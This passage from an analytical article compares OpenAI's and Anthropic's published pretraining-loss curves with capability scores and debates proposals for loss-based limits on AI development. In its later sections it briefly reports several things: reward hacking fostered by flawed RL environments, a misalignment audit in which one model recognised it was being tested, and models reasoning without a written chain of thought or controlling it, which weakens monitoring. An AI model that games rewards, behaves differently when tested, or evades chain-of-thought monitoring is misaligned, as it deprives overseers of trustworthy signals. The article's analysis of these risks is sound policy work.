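These objections apply more strongly to some rows of the disclosure table than to others. Complete environments and training code would help a competitor most, and some of them belong partly to suppliers. A rounded total for RL compute, with a note on what it includes, would help a competitor far less and would settle several of the disputes about scaling. OpenAI seems to accept part of this in principle. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes the company as saying that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the companies that build them. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some figures of this kind, but they concerned pretraining loss. Neither company has said how much compute its RL takes.

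## November and December 2026: What the pretraining-loss figures show

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onward in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss to set common limits on AI development. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the same kind of curve for Anthropic's Claude models and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

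Large developers rarely publish pretraining-loss figures, which bear directly on what RL contributes. Pretraining loss is a property of the base model, so post-training cannot change it. If two models have the same loss but one does much better on capability tests, the difference probably arose after pretraining.

### What the number means

To measure loss, a developer runs the base model over text that it did not train on and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

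loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability given to token *i*. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is (0.105 + 0.693 + 1.609)/3 = 0.80. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.23, so log-perplexity and loss are the same number. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.904 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 40% on average (a geometric mean). At 0.761 the figure is 47%.

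OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Anthropic uses different text and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. A loss of 0.279 for a Claude model and 0.904 for an OpenAI model therefore does not mean that the Claude model is three times as good at prediction.

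### Models with the same loss

Kaplan presented the losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The values below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on his post. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, gives the same figures for these models, some of them rounded.

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | AECI |
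|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at practically the same loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model without o1's reasoning training, has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scores 10 points higher. If the whole of that gain came from better pretraining, each reduction of 0.01 in loss was worth about 3.6 points. At that rate, OpenAI would have had to lower the loss by 0.043 to match o1's gain through pretraining alone. o3's loss is only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, which would account for less than one of the 22 points between them.

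This rate of conversion between loss and AECI score holds only near GPT-4o, if it holds at all. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761 and an AECI score of 176.4. Its loss is 0.141 lower than o3's, which at the same rate would raise the score by about 50 points. Its score is only 27.4 points higher, and some of that gain must come from more post-training.

The near-equal losses also support Ord's assumptions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from the same base as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that o3's base model was not much better than o1's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* describes GPT-4o as the foundation for both o1 and o3, which would explain why the three losses are so close.

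### What the comparison does not isolate

The gap between GPT-4o and o1 could come from any difference between them except how well their base models predict OpenAI's code, so RLVR is only one possible cause. Post-training also includes SFT, preference training and distillation, any of which can raise a score without changing the loss. Anthropic's October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, gained 2.9 points before Anthropic had released a reasoning model. Some of the gains of o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also come from longer answers, so o1 would not gain the full 15.5 points if its answers were the same length as GPT-4o's.

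RL is still the most likely main cause of o1's improvement, since OpenAI credited RL when it released the model and o1 had no stronger reasoning model to imitate. o3 could have learned partly from o1's outputs, in which case some of its improvement would have come from the RL that OpenAI had done on o1.

Base models with equal loss on one kind of text can still differ. One could have learned more science or natural language without getting better at predicting one company's code. Pachocki himself warns that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what those models trained on. Late pretraining can also make a model easier to train with RL, for instance by including more worked solutions, and this might hardly change the loss on code.

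Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the AECI as an internal fork of Epoch AI's index, so AECI scores should not be compared with the public ones. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their publicly available form. This makes comparisons between the companies unfair to OpenAI, but it matters less when comparing o1 with GPT-4o, since both are OpenAI models.

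No outsider can rerun any of these measurements, because neither company has released the base models or the test text. But the two companies agree on the central point, even though it weakens OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI lists as one weakness of perplexity that chain-of-thought reasoning brings "a drastic increase in capabilities" without reducing perplexity.

### Flat until GPT-5.2, then a steep fall

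OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, then hardly changed for almost three years. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November reached 0.732. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. It says AI systems automating the work played a smaller part, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

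Anthropic's curve also became steeper, but by less. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.0015 a month. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or 0.0036 a month. Part of the difference comes from seeing Anthropic's work sooner, because the later period ends with an unreleased model while the earlier one compares released models.

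Mythos Preview did much better on benchmarks than earlier Claude models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* mentions a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company, that Anthropic had enlarged or improved pretraining. The curve gives this some support, since Mythos Preview's loss was 0.029 below that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But several models came out between the two, so the comparison cannot show how much of that fall came with Mythos Preview.

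### Toby Ord's doubt about the curve

Mowshowitz reports in thezvi that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits there is little held-out data.

One possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 180. If the old tokenizer splits the file into 200 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits it into only 190, the loss is about 0.95. The new tokenizer does have a larger vocabulary, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not explain why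 o1 and GPT-4o have the same loss, since both use the new tokenizer, and it could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The choice of text could also distort the curve. If newer models trained on code that resembles OpenAI's snapshot, perhaps because later versions of the same programs entered the training data, their loss on it would fall without a similar improvement on other text. A result from Microsoft is some evidence against this. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same test set with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. So a model from outside OpenAI can reach a loss well below the level where OpenAI's own models stayed until GPT-5.2. But Microsoft has had access to the test set and is a close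 partner of OpenAI, so a result from a developer without those ties would be a better check.

Anthropic's curve is further evidence that pretraining improved, because it uses different text. It does not confirm how sharp OpenAI's turn was, because both curves would also fit a fairly smooth improvement at both companies that the choice of text exaggerated on OpenAI's chart.

### RL's share of the gains in 2026

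If OpenAI's curve is roughly right, post-training produced nearly all of the company's progress in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining became an important source again in 2026. RL's share of OpenAI's gains would then have fallen, even if RL contributed as much as before.

Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's recent models show that post-training still made a difference in 2026:

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
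|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.1 scores 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with almost the same loss, and Opus 5.5 scores higher than the August internal model despite its higher loss. Differences of about two to five points therefore seem to arise after pretraining. From Fable 5 to the November model, scores rose by 16.4 points in total, and lower loss mostly went with higher scores. Anthropic was presumably improving its RL in the same months, so the table cannot show how much of that rise would have occurred with the old post-training.

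There may be no exact way to divide the credit between pretraining and RL, because better pretraining can also make RL more effective, as it did in the chess experiments. In an invented example, an old base model scores 100 without RL and 115 with it, while a new base model scores 110 without RL and 135 with it. The total improvement from the old model without RL to the new model with RL is 35 points. RL accounts for 15 of those points if it is added before the better pretraining, and 25 if it is added after. Both answers are correct, so even a developer with all the internal data would have to choose between them.

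An analysis METR published on 24 November gives another reason for caution. According to 机器之心, METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, without a similar acceleration in ECI. The improvement in pretraining may have mattered less than the loss suggests, or gains from RL may have slowed while those from pretraining grew. An artifact of the kind Ord suspects would also produce this mismatch.

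Capability progress at Anthropic has accelerated too, but by a smaller factor. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a separate METR review, which estimated that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. That contribution could have improved pretraining, RL or both, so the finding does not help to separate their effects.

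### Pachocki's case for limits based on loss

Pachocki begins his argument for loss with the history of language models. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively at about 0.91, and models became highly capable in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and he writes that it began to get groundbreaking results once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further major abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

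Benchmarks cannot detect an ability that nobody has thought to test, and they stop being useful once models score near the maximum. Loss has neither problem, and a developer can measure it before RL begins. Pachocki therefore proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they meet a stated goal in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such goal would be to develop a successor to current methods of chain-of-thought monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has not proposed a first limit or a date.

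The weak part of the case is the step from loss to particular abilities. Mowshowitz objects that almost everything about AI models improves over time, so mathematical ability can jump as loss falls without the lower loss causing it. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that they were not predictable. But if lower loss reliably brings some new abilities, a limit can be useful without precise forecasts, because its purpose is to stop developers before those unknown abilities appear.

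Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how low loss can go. Program code is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. If the minimum for OpenAI's test text were 0.65, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would have removed 11% of the avoidable loss, and the almost equal step from GPT-6.2 Astra to the November model would have removed 26%. Equal reductions in loss could therefore mean increasingly large improvements, and evenly spaced limits would become less strict in practice.

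A more practical obstacle is that companies use different tokenizers and test texts, which makes their losses hard to compare. Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes rather than by the number of tokens. Developers would also need common test texts that none of them had trained on.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to basing a limit on it. The first, which follows from the equal-loss comparison, is that a rule based only on loss would miss the kind of progress that dominated 2024 and 2025. A limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, and allowed o3, at 0.902, although o3 scores 12 points higher on AECI.

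A developer could also make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business. Developers usually reduce the size of each update towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. By changing that schedule, a company could report a higher loss and still get the same performance after RL. It could also add other training objectives or use test text in an unfamiliar format. Customers never see the loss, so a worse figure does not hurt sales. But a company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or misreporting the results.

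Kaplan's third objection is that limits on pretraining would push companies towards heavier RL on smaller base models, which he considers more dangerous. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Heavier RL would reinforce the reward hacking that flawed environments allow.

Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four models that went through post-training in the same period. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, and scores fell as the base model got larger and stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. A larger problem is that the audit compares base models of different strength, so it does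 not show that more RL on the same base makes behaviour worse. Testing that would require training one base model with different amounts of RL.

Stronger pretraining has risks too, because a stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes its chain of thought less useful for monitoring. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without a written chain of thought. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. He expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, and still regards limiting pretraining alone as the greater risk.

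Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three other measures: general capability after post-training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Under this proposal, outside evaluators would work inside the companies to test unreleased models, and a company would wait some days before using a new model in its own research. Anthropic had announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

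The disagreement is narrower than some press coverage suggests, since Pachocki also wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Loss can be measured before RL begins, but it cannot show what RL adds. A capability index includes RL's effect, but it can be measured only after the developer has trained the model and perhaps begun to use it internally.

### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

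Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and many used far less. IT之家 attributes this statement to Kaplan, while 机器之心 attributes it to a post by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, and says Kaplan explained the reason. Better algorithms have raised capabilities so quickly that total training compute has become a much poorer guide to them than loss is. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

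Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note on Willison's blog (2025). Most of the models it released in 2026 evidently stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, even though their AECI scores rose by about 30 points or more.

Many of Anthropic's strongest models may therefore fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds in California's and New York's laws. The company would probably still have duties under these laws if any of its models exceeded the threshold, but duties tied to releasing a frontier model might not cover the smaller ones. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover more of them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

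It is unclear whether Anthropic's figure includes RL. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it, which could mean that he counts RL separately. If he does, a model whose pretraining stayed under 10²⁶ could still exceed California's threshold, which counts RL. If Anthropic did include RL, its statement sets a very loose upper limit on RL compute for most of its 2026 models, roughly 10,000 times the compute of R1-Zero's run.
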